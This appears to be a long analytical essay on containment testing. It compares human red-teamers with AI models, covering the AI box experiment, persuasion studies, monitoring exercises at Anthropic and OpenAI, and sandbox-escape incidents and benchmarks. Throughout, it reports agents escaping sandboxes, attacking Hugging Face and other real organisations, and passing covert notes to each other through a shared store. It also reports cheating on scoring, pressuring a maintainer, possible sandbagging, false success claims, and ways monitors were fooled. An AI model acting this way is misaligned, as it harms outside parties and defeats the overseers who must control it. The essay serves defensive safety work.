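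The guards were also volunteers, and the first two volunteered because they held a strong opinion on the question. This may have made them harder to persuade than most people, or easier, since they cared enough about arguments over AI to spend two hours on one. In 2002, Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list, asked why the guards had wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that other people question each guard in public beforehand so that readers could judge how committed he was. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time, but he doesn't mention any such questioning in his account of the later runs.

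Yudkowsky won both of the runs with little money at stake and one of the three with more. These results are too few to show that guards resist better when they have more to lose. If three of five runs end in release, chance alone will put both low-stakes runs among those three 30 percent of the time. The later guards also had different convictions from the earlier ones, which may explain the results better than the money does.

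A player with a bet on the game has much less at stake than a real guard. The *Lord of the Rings* essay doubts that Yudkowsky could talk a prison guard into freeing him within a few hours. A player also knows that no AI will escape, whatever he types. But a real engineer has reasons to say yes that the player lacks, for instance when a project can't continue until the agent's request is approved. People also now face persuasion by AI outside such games. In a UK test discussed below, an agent pressured a software maintainer.

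The guard may not consult anyone, which removes an ordinary safeguard. A commenter on the frustrated player's report says he would answer a real boxed AI by sleeping on its argument and discussing it with other smart people. In the game, if a guard asks for a week to think, the AI player announces that the week has passed, and the guard still has no second opinion. Yudkowsky listed variants closer to a company's situation, such as a committee of guards, or a third party who judges whether a guard has accepted a gift that lets the AI escape. He left others to try them.

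There is also some doubt about what persuaded the guards. When a mailing-list member objected that the AI player might lie about following the protocol, Yudkowsky replied that only the guard can announce a release. This rule prevents the AI player from inventing a win but does not establish why the guard gave in. A critic argues in *About the AI box experiment* that a run shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade somebody to post a message saying they let him out.

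A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay describes how that could happen without the guard believing in the imaginary AI. The AI player might argue that a publicised failure to escape would make people complacent about real AI, so the responsible thing is for the guard to announce a release. This could work on somebody playing a publicised game, but it would be useless to an AI agent asking an engineer for network access. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone or otherwise violating the spirit of the experiment, and says he used no special trick and won "the hard way". Outsiders can't check the players' accounts without transcripts.

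### The secret transcripts

Yudkowsky defended the secrecy in another message of July 2002. He argued that people who read the transcripts would say that they would not have been convinced. Without knowing what happened to the guard, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He added that he did not want anyone else to know the "human root password", a joking comparison with the password that gives full control of a computer. Secrecy also spares both players embarrassment, so the AI player can try things that he would not do in public.

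His main argument for secrecy has some force. He was disputing the claim that no words could persuade the guard, and seeing through one argument does not show that the others would fail. But secrecy makes the runs nearly useless for improving containment. A referee can check a repair by repeating a tester's steps, but not if the steps are an argument the referee has never seen. Nor can the referee tell whether the argument relied on the guard's sympathy, his tiredness, his theories about AI or the fact that he was playing a game, each of which would call for a different remedy.

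Secrecy also rules out training guards on the arguments. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay suspects that hearing a persuasive argument in advance has an "immunizing" effect, making a guard more likely to hold out against it later. Organisers could test this guess if they had the arguments. A reasonable compromise would be to show transcripts to a few reviewers under restrictions, as with a working attack route. The protocol already allows disclosure if both players consent.

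If the guards reported their decisions honestly, even one release refutes the claim that no person would ever open the box. The first two guards also show that people can misjudge their own resistance, since both had been confident that they would refuse. But the runs do not show how often guards in general would yield or which guards are most at risk.

### Measured persuasion

In 2002, a person had to play the AI because no AI could fill the role. Researchers can now compare people with real models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) does this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, several of whom work at AISI, first released the paper in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and have since revised it.

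In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about a nonpolitical topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants then rated the position again, and the researchers measured persuasion as the percentage-point difference in final agreement between those who talked to a persuader and those who had the nonpolitical chat.

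The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders and offered the best performers up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policy positions for everyone.

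| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Tournament practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

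The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and nobody beat the AI's average.

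The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it reply more slowly and briefly. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When held to roughly their speed and length, the AI did exactly as well as they did, with a margin of error of under 2 points. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. This fits the researchers' explanation that the AI wins by supplying more information, although the limits changed other things too.

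In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded people to act, though only with a very small sum.

### A human player in place of a current model

Yudkowsky reasoned that if he could talk his way out, a far more capable AI could too. The persuasion experiments give this inference some support for current models, since even well-prepared experts did worse than the AI on average. A company whose guard gives in to a human player should therefore expect that a current model might persuade him as well. The company learns much less if the guard holds out.

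The comparison is indirect, however. The participants had no duty to resist and lost nothing by changing their minds, and agreeing more strongly with a policy is very different from handing over a password. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they tested, and that the AI's lead may not extend to speech or to persuaders whom the audience already trusts. Nobody in these experiments played a guard, so the AI's lead over the debaters cannot be used to estimate its chance of escape.

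When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would do little to help a company whose engineer had already approved a connection, because the agent needs his approval only once.

The finding about speed may be more useful. Lampson considered limiting the rate of channels he could not close, and a company could do the same with the messages an agent sends to the person who approves its requests. In the experiments, short, slow messages removed the AI's advantage over expert humans but left it as persuasive as a coached debater. Participants were also largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, so an approver should check an agent's factual claims against another source before granting a request.

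For the same reasons, a tester who writes every message herself is a weak substitute for a current model when the target is a human approver. The invented company banned AI assistants because it was testing a technical boundary. If it later adds its engineers to the scope, it could let a current model draft the messages while the tester chooses which ones to send. She would still decide when to stop, and the engineers would face closer to the amount of argument the real agent could produce.

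## What have exercises inside AI companies found?

In early 2026, David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the obstacles, other than an engineer who approves requests, between an AI agent and the rest of the company. According to 80,000 Hours, he was asked to think like an evil Claude, which included working out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. This is the main published case of a person taking an AI system's place inside an AI company. Rein took part in a related exercise at OpenAI that summer, and almost no others are publicly documented.

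### Three weeks at Anthropic

An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise, which METR describes as separate from the risk assessment it was preparing at the time. Many of the monitoring and security systems that Rein tested had already appeared in Anthropic's public report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, according to 4o4-ai's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, an anonymous summary of METR's post on the exercise. Anthropic employees gave Rein feedback throughout.

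The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming.

That qualification matters because current models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. Rein could plan in his head, or in notes that no monitor saw. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. That conclusion depends on a monitor reading the reasoning, and on the reasoning showing what the model intends to do.

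According to 80,000 Hours, Rein also thought Anthropic's monitoring could easily miss any one rogue action by a hostile Claude. But an agent would need many actions to achieve much, and he expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most. This is one expert's judgement, and a three-week exercise could not have confirmed the upper end of his estimate.

Anthropic has repaired some of the weaknesses. According to 4o4-ai, METR concluded that none of them "severely" undermined the major claims of Anthropic's sabotage report, though they could still have weakened those claims to a lesser degree.

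Rein also turned his work into a test for models. He compiled 32 strategies for evading the monitoring, 16 that worked and 16 that did not, and Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance when asked to tell them apart. The test is a rough measure because it has so few items. A model that guessed on every item would get between 11 and 21 right about 95 percent of the time, so a model with a slight ability at the task could still score near chance.

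### Means, motive and opportunity

METR used the exercise as evidence in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then the public one.

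"Means" refers to what the agents could do. METR drew on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours gives an example of poor judgement outside security. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and in four runs it made nothing.

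METR relied mainly on recorded misbehaviour to assess motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents, including sandbox escapes, faked results and attempts to cover tracks. When one programming task was hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat the scoring in about 80 percent of attempts. An agent that will cheat to finish a task might also take computing power to finish it, and 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason a model in mid-2026 would start a rogue deployment. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular account to reach another AI model. The account had run out of credit, so Opus found a free model online and used that.

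These motives are limited. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour or to benchmarks meant to measure a model's inclinations.

An agent's opportunity to cause harm depends on the company's safeguards. Agents often inherit the permissions of the employee they work for, but some assets have further protection. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two users to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although the systems varied in quality.

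METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours says that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity, but METR's "plausibly" is safer because nobody had observed such a deployment from start to finish.

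The second part depends on the agents' weakness at long, delicate work. To survive for weeks, an agent would have to avoid mistakes in everything that leaves a trace, from its written reasoning to the company's billing records. If an agent got each step right 98 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 13 percent of the time. Real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, but recovery is harder when the mistake alerts an investigator.

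### What depends on the human tester

Rein's exercise provides evidence mostly about opportunity, and only at Anthropic. It showed that a skilled person with inside knowledge could defeat some of the company's monitoring. It provides no evidence about motive, because his brief told him to try to escape detection. On means, he contributed the set of 32 strategies, but the evidence is the models' scores.

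METR had no comparable exercise to draw on for Google, Meta or OpenAI when it wrote the report. It based its conclusions about their safeguards on tests of their models and on what the companies told it. Anthropic may therefore look worse than the others only because it was the first to let an outsider try. The claim that agents could not sustain a rogue deployment is based more on the model tests than on the exercise by Rein, who was better at strategy than the agents he stood in for.

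An exercise with one tester at one company cannot show how much another tester would have found, or whether the untested systems were better or worse. The near-chance score on Rein's strategies also may not hold for newer models. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Anthropic's repairs have also changed the systems that Rein tested.

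### Why a test of monitoring is wider than a sandbox test

The invented company asked whether data could leave a sandbox. An agent with an employee's permissions can do harm with the access it already has, so it may never need to cross a sandbox's boundary. The important question is then whether anyone notices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) likewise treats monitoring, which detects bad behaviour and allows a response, as a separate safeguard from security measures, which limit what an AI system can access or affect.

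Monitoring can fail because the monitor never receives the agent's activity, because it misclassifies that activity, or because nobody responds to a correct alarm in time. A tester therefore has to examine the software, its coverage across the company and the habits of the staff. The exercise can also measure what a sandbox test cannot, such as the share of agent activity that goes unmonitored.

Rein's success against the monitors does not show that he could have escaped a well-built sandbox. Likewise, a sandbox holding for ten days would not show whether the security staff were watching.

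### The exercise at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, Rein and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Rein and Kaufman (2026) call the exercise a pilot in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They could read the company's code, its internal documentation, and the monitor's instructions and configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

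METR mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. The exercise was partly an audit, because METR interviewed the engineers who built the monitor, which an agent could not normally do. METR found several new weaknesses and estimated that between 75 and 94 percent of internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The rest was outside the system altogether. A monitor could also miss bad behaviour in eligible traffic, so the share that OpenAI was effectively watching may have been lower.

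This second exercise makes it less likely that the weaknesses at Anthropic were unique to that company. But the two exercises were not fully independent, because Rein took part in both and probably brought ideas from the first to OpenAI.

The findings apply to the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it, and by 18 August had described a new set-up meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A tester could check these claims, but Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate the changes. OpenAI also says it has repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, which METR and Redwood have not verified.

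### What companies disclose

The same OpenAI post of 18 August mentions another exercise. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, partly because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. During the pause, OpenAI "further hardened and red-teamed our research environments". The post does not identify the testers, the scope or the results. It is unclear whether people took the agents' place, attacked from outside, or used other models to do the testing. OpenAI also lists security changes, such as stronger sandboxes and the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services, but does not link any of them to a finding from the exercise.

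On other occasions, OpenAI has disclosed more about what testers did. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked the company's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's team found two new weaknesses and built an attack that worked about half the time. This was not a containment exercise, because the team played an outside attacker rather than the AI.

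| Exercise | Testers | Scope | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | One METR researcher | Subset of agent monitoring and internal security | New weaknesses; some repaired |
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Internal agent monitoring as of 21 July | New weaknesses; estimate of coverage; repairs not verified by the testers |
| OpenAI's research environments, announced August 2026 | Not stated | Not stated beyond "research environments" | None |
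| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | One product, attacked from outside | Two weaknesses; attack worked about half the time |

The statement about the research environments has almost no value as evidence by itself. It establishes only that OpenAI says it did something it calls red-teaming, which could have found a serious failure, found no problems, or been an afternoon's work by one engineer.

Even the fuller accounts were published on terms the companies had negotiated. A company could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without public notice until it had approved the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether any did. Those that stayed could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR pointed out a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither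 solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. A commenter under METR's summary is less impressed, arguing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

The terms at OpenAI were tighter on publication. The company received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The Straits Times reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Both organizations said they expected more transparency in future.

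Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, and future models might learn from it in training. Companies also worry that evaluators working inside them could carry proprietary information to rivals. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information. A company could still say who the testers were, which systems they covered and how long they had. It could also publish the number of weaknesses in each class, and how many it had repaired, without describing the attacks.

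Giving evaluators more access has not always led to more public disclosure. According to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026), the employee-like access that Anthropic granted METR in October 2026 raised questions about independence and transparency. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR acknowledges that the public version of that study omits some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check its reasoning.

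METR has also agreed to investigate four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* gives the terms announced in September: an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included neither a report on the investigation nor a second Frontier Risk Report, which METR had tentatively planned for late 2026. However, the list also omits the first Frontier Risk Report.

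## Does a human tester find what a model would find?

The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI relied on one or two people who could read internal documents and question engineers. A model in their place would usually know less about the company but could try far more routes. None of the known exercises set a person and a model against the same containment from the same starting position, so nobody has measured the difference directly. Some indirect evidence comes from 2026, when several models got out of test environments or misused the access they had. For each incident, one can ask whether a tester would have found the route first, and whether anybody would have sent her to look there.

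### What people and models do well

A tester who knows the organisation can recognise when to stop. She can also work out which system is worth reaching, who might notice, and which of several steps is least likely to set off an alarm. Anthropic's models scored near chance on Rein's 32 evasion strategies, which suggests that models were poor at this in early 2026.

Much of security testing consists of trying things that do not work, and models do not get tired or bored. Many can also work at once. OpenAI warns in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that agents can persist across tasks, share what they discover, and combine weaknesses into attacks that may not be apparent to someone assessing each weakness separately.

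### OpenAI's agents and the component store

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and with some safeguards switched off. They fetched software from an internal component store much like the invented company's. Starting on 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet, where they found exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for solutions to their evaluation tasks.

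Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the component store as an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Agents left notes for each other there.

A tester could probably have found an earlier version of this channel on her first day. In May, the agents all used the same credentials for the store, which let them write notes there without exploiting any flaw. Anyone who listed the places the account could write to would have seen the possibility.

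It is harder to judge whether a human tester would have found the unknown flaw. Specialists find such flaws for a living, and this store seems to have had several. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that the release notes for a newer version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. A specialist who spent weeks on the store alone would have had a fair chance of finding one of them, but a tester with ten days for the whole sandbox would have had a smaller chance.

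The tester could have looked only if the store was in scope, and organisers may exclude a service that the whole company uses. OpenAI ran its own copy of the store, so it could have built a second copy for testers to attack.

Even the invented company's exercise would have missed the agents' notes, although it put a copy of the store in scope. Its rules forbid contact between the two testers, so neither could have shown that one agent can reach another through the store. If one had, the claim under test would still have been true, because it allows an agent to exchange data with the store. The company should add a second claim, that agents in different sandboxes cannot exchange data with each other. One tester with two sandboxes could check it.

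However, a tester's report might not have changed much at OpenAI, because the company already had evidence of the problem. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the store down, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

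OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. This can happen when engineers repair the reported route and nobody looks for variations on it before work resumes. A containment exercise could have helped by attacking the rebuilt store and testing whether the staff on call would stop a suspicious run.

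### "A capable human attacker"

Hugging Face wrote in its technical timeline of the July 2026 attack that a "capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws". If that is true of the whole attack, a human tester is a better substitute for a model than the number of agents suggests. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces the passage, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the company's timeline to 27 July.

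Hugging Face then lists the flaws it means: unsafe processing of datasets, exposed cloud metadata (information about rented servers), overly broad access, and long-lived credentials. All four describe the break-in at Hugging Face, and the list does not include the unknown flaw in OpenAI's component store. A commentary in SC Media by the head of a security firm repeats the claim but names the store's flaw first among those a person could have found. Hugging Face's passage does not support that wider claim and provides no evidence about whether a person could have escaped OpenAI's sandbox.

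The narrower claim is plausible, because these are common kinds of weakness and a company gains little by calling its own weaknesses ordinary. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly says that the attacker used known techniques with new speed and autonomy. Still, flaws look easier to find after somebody has found them, and Hugging Face does not describe any test in which a person tried to find these.

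The company also qualifies its remark by crediting the agents' success to how much they explored. It reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, most of which led nowhere. On the busiest day, noze counts 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds over 24 hours. A person who took one action a minute for eight hours a day would need about 37 working days for all 17,600. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because an experienced attacker would skip many of the dead ends and script some of the other actions. But the agents had to find a chain of weaknesses across several systems, and a person who could find each weakness might well run out of time before finding the whole chain.

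No exercise at OpenAI would have found these four flaws, because they were in the systems of a third party, Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have hired its own testers, but they would have been ordinary penetration testers playing an outside attacker.

### An open connection at an outside evaluator

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All three incidents began in environments run by Irregular, where a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open.

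In the most damaging incident, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 mistakenly attacked a company with a matching name and reached several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

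A tester would have found the open connection within minutes by requesting a page from an outside server. Anthropic says that checking every internet access path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Nobody sent a human tester to this sandbox, which belonged to a supplier, Irregular. A company planning an exercise thinks first of its own sandboxes. Anthropic had been using models to probe the sandboxes for its own training and evaluation work since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but it admits that its security effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A human exercise with the same scope would have missed them too. Irregular could have authorised a test of its own environment, or Anthropic could have required one in the contract.

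A human tester would have been much less useful for predicting what the models did next. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account at the registry, which required an email address, and to get one it tried to obtain a phone number and the money to pay for it. Anthropic thinks that a human participant who had to go this far would probably have realised she was no longer in an exercise. She would have reported the open connection and stopped. The company would have learnt that the boundary was missing, but not that one of its models would use the connection to attack people outside the exercise.

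Anthropic has also changed its explanation of why the models carried on. In July it largely accepted the models' claim that they believed everything they saw was a simulation. It later blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

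In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. An exercise with a human in the model's place could not have produced even a rough estimate of how often a model takes such actions.

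### Internet access without a boundary

On 4 August, AISI reported another incident, from cybersecurity testing in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, again without the usual cyber safeguards. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including the pressure on a software maintainer described earlier.

This case shows a limit of ordinary containment exercises that put a person in the model's position. There was no network boundary to get past, so a tester would have had nothing to find. The model was limited instead by an expectation about its behavior, which a professional would have met. She could have helped beforehand by listing the harm that an agent with open access might do to strangers, but she could do that planning without taking the agent's place.

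To learn how often a model oversteps, a company has to run the model itself many times. If the true rate is 10 in 122, ten runs have about a 43 percent chance of including no overstepping.

### Planted weaknesses

The incidents show what models did when something had gone wrong, but they include no controlled comparison. SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI helped to develop and which first appeared in March 2026, gives models a known set of weaknesses to find. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 tasks. In each, the model can run commands inside a container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the core of its operating system with the machine it runs on. That machine is a virtual machine, and the marker is a file on it, outside the container, so a model that reaches the marker is still isolated.

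The researchers planted a known weakness in each task, either a misconfiguration or a published flaw in outdated software. Nobody was watching for intruders. The model was told that it was in a container and had to get out, but not what the weakness was.

Each model made five attempts at each task, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The large models usually escaped when experts estimated that a security professional would need less than half an hour. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. No model solved the hardest tasks, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that these would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

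If the estimates are right, a good tester could have found every planted weakness, and the best models of late 2025 were less capable than such a tester. The estimates may be wrong because they are experts' judgements, not measurements of how long people took, although two other experts largely agreed with the first.

The models' lag ended within two months of publication, when the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the model's destructive exploits. They count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the attack. A professional tester would be more careful, since she has to explain any damage to the client.

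AISI reports that every successful breakout in the original tests used a previously disclosed weakness. This is weak evidence about whether models can find new ones, because the researchers had restricted the tasks to known weaknesses. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws a few months later.

The models did, however, find four routes that the designers had not planned. Some relied on default credentials that the designers had left in the virtual machine. The designers overlooked these even though they were security-minded and were building the sandbox specifically for escape attempts. A human tester attacking the sandbox might also have noticed what its builders missed, so the result supports a second look by either a human or a model. But models can repeat the search cheaply, since many of the attempts cost around a dollar each.

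### Asking a model to test its own sandbox

Anthropic now has unreleased models try to escape from its virtual machines so that engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find. It asks outside evaluators to use the model under evaluation in a similar way, and recommends doing this at length before any evaluation begins. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

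The method avoids the main doubt about human testers, since the attacker in the test is the same model that will later be in the sandbox. But the model may not try its best. Marchand and colleagues recorded how often models stopped working on a task before their budget ran out:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Failed attempts in which the model gave up early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 0% |
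| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 80% |

The two Claude models failed while still trying, so their failures are evidence about their ability. GPT-5.2's failures are harder to interpret. It did much worse than its predecessor GPT-5, which succeeded in 50 percent of attempts. In almost half its attempts, GPT-5.2 wrote something that resembled a refusal, often asking whether it had authorisation. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they could not establish the cause. A company that had tested its sandbox only with GPT-5.2 might have concluded that the sandbox had stopped the model when the model had given up.

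The log shows when a model gives up, but a model could hold back deliberately by continuing to search where it expected to find nothing, and its log would look like an honest failure. It would have a motive to do this if it expected to need the escape route later. Nobody can say with confidence how likely this is in current models. A company that tests containment because it does not fully trust the model should not let that model be the only tester.

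The company can partly guard against a model holding back findings by using one from another developer, which is less likely to share a motive for doing so. It can also plant weaknesses and count how many the model reports, as it might with a human tester. A model that reports nine out of ten was trying on those nine, but it might still keep quiet about a real weakness, so the planted ones should look real.

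The opposite error is also possible, because some models try harder to escape when nobody has asked them to. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed in their notes. The agents had been trained to persist, and impossible tasks led them to search their surroundings. By contrast, an instruction to escape may remind a model that escaping is forbidden.

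A company should therefore also run the model inside a second sandbox, give it an ordinary task that it can complete only by going out of bounds, and watch what it does. Anthropic has added a task of this kind to its testing before release. A human tester can't stand in for the model here, because she knows she is testing the containment.

### When to use people, models or both

Human testers are the better choice when the target is an organisation or a live system, where somebody has to judge when to stop. They are also better at choosing what to test. A person or a model could easily have found the open connection at Irregular, but a person had to ask whose environments the company depends on. To test a human approver, it still seems best to have a model draft the messages and the tester decide which to send, as described earlier.

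Models are well suited to testing a replica that has many possible routes, where mistakes do no harm and most attempts will fail. They are also needed to find out how a model behaves, such as whether it will attack a real system that it happens to reach. A company that will run hundreds of agents at once should test with many at once, because the most troubling behaviour at OpenAI involved agents that were supposed to be separate.

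A shared service like the component store calls for both. In SandboxEscapeBench, telling Opus 4.5 what kind of weakness to look for roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, although GPT-5 gained little. A tester who suspects a weakness in a particular service could tell several models about it and let them try variations. She should then try to reproduce whatever they report, since some models claim success when they have failed. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87 percent of the failed attempts that the researchers checked. OpenAI is planning a similar mixture. Its security and red teams are making the first assessments of its research environments while it develops agents to test them continuously.

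The invented company can do this without redesigning its exercise. After the two testers have filed their reports, it can run its current model in the same replica a few thousand times, first with an instruction to escape and then with tasks that it can't complete within the rules. The testers go first so that the model's findings don't influence theirs. When the next model is ready, the company can repeat the model runs for much less than hiring the testers again would cost. It can bring back a human tester when the sandbox or the services around it have changed.

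## What does it prove when the tester cannot get out?

The invented company's two testers each spent ten working days in the replica, and neither reached the marker. Their failures limit how easy escape can be for testers of this kind with ten days and the agent's access, but they do not establish the company's claim that an agent cannot exchange data with outside machines. One verified escape would have refuted that claim and required the company to withdraw it, however skilled the tester was and however long she took.

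A tester who misses the marker may still have refuted the company's claim. Tester A's seventh weakness gave her read access to a service that the agent should not be able to use. If that service runs on a machine outside the sandbox and is not the component store, her access already refutes the claim. We assume from here on that the referee has confirmed that all 16 weaknesses lie inside the sandbox.

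### How much a run of failures rules out

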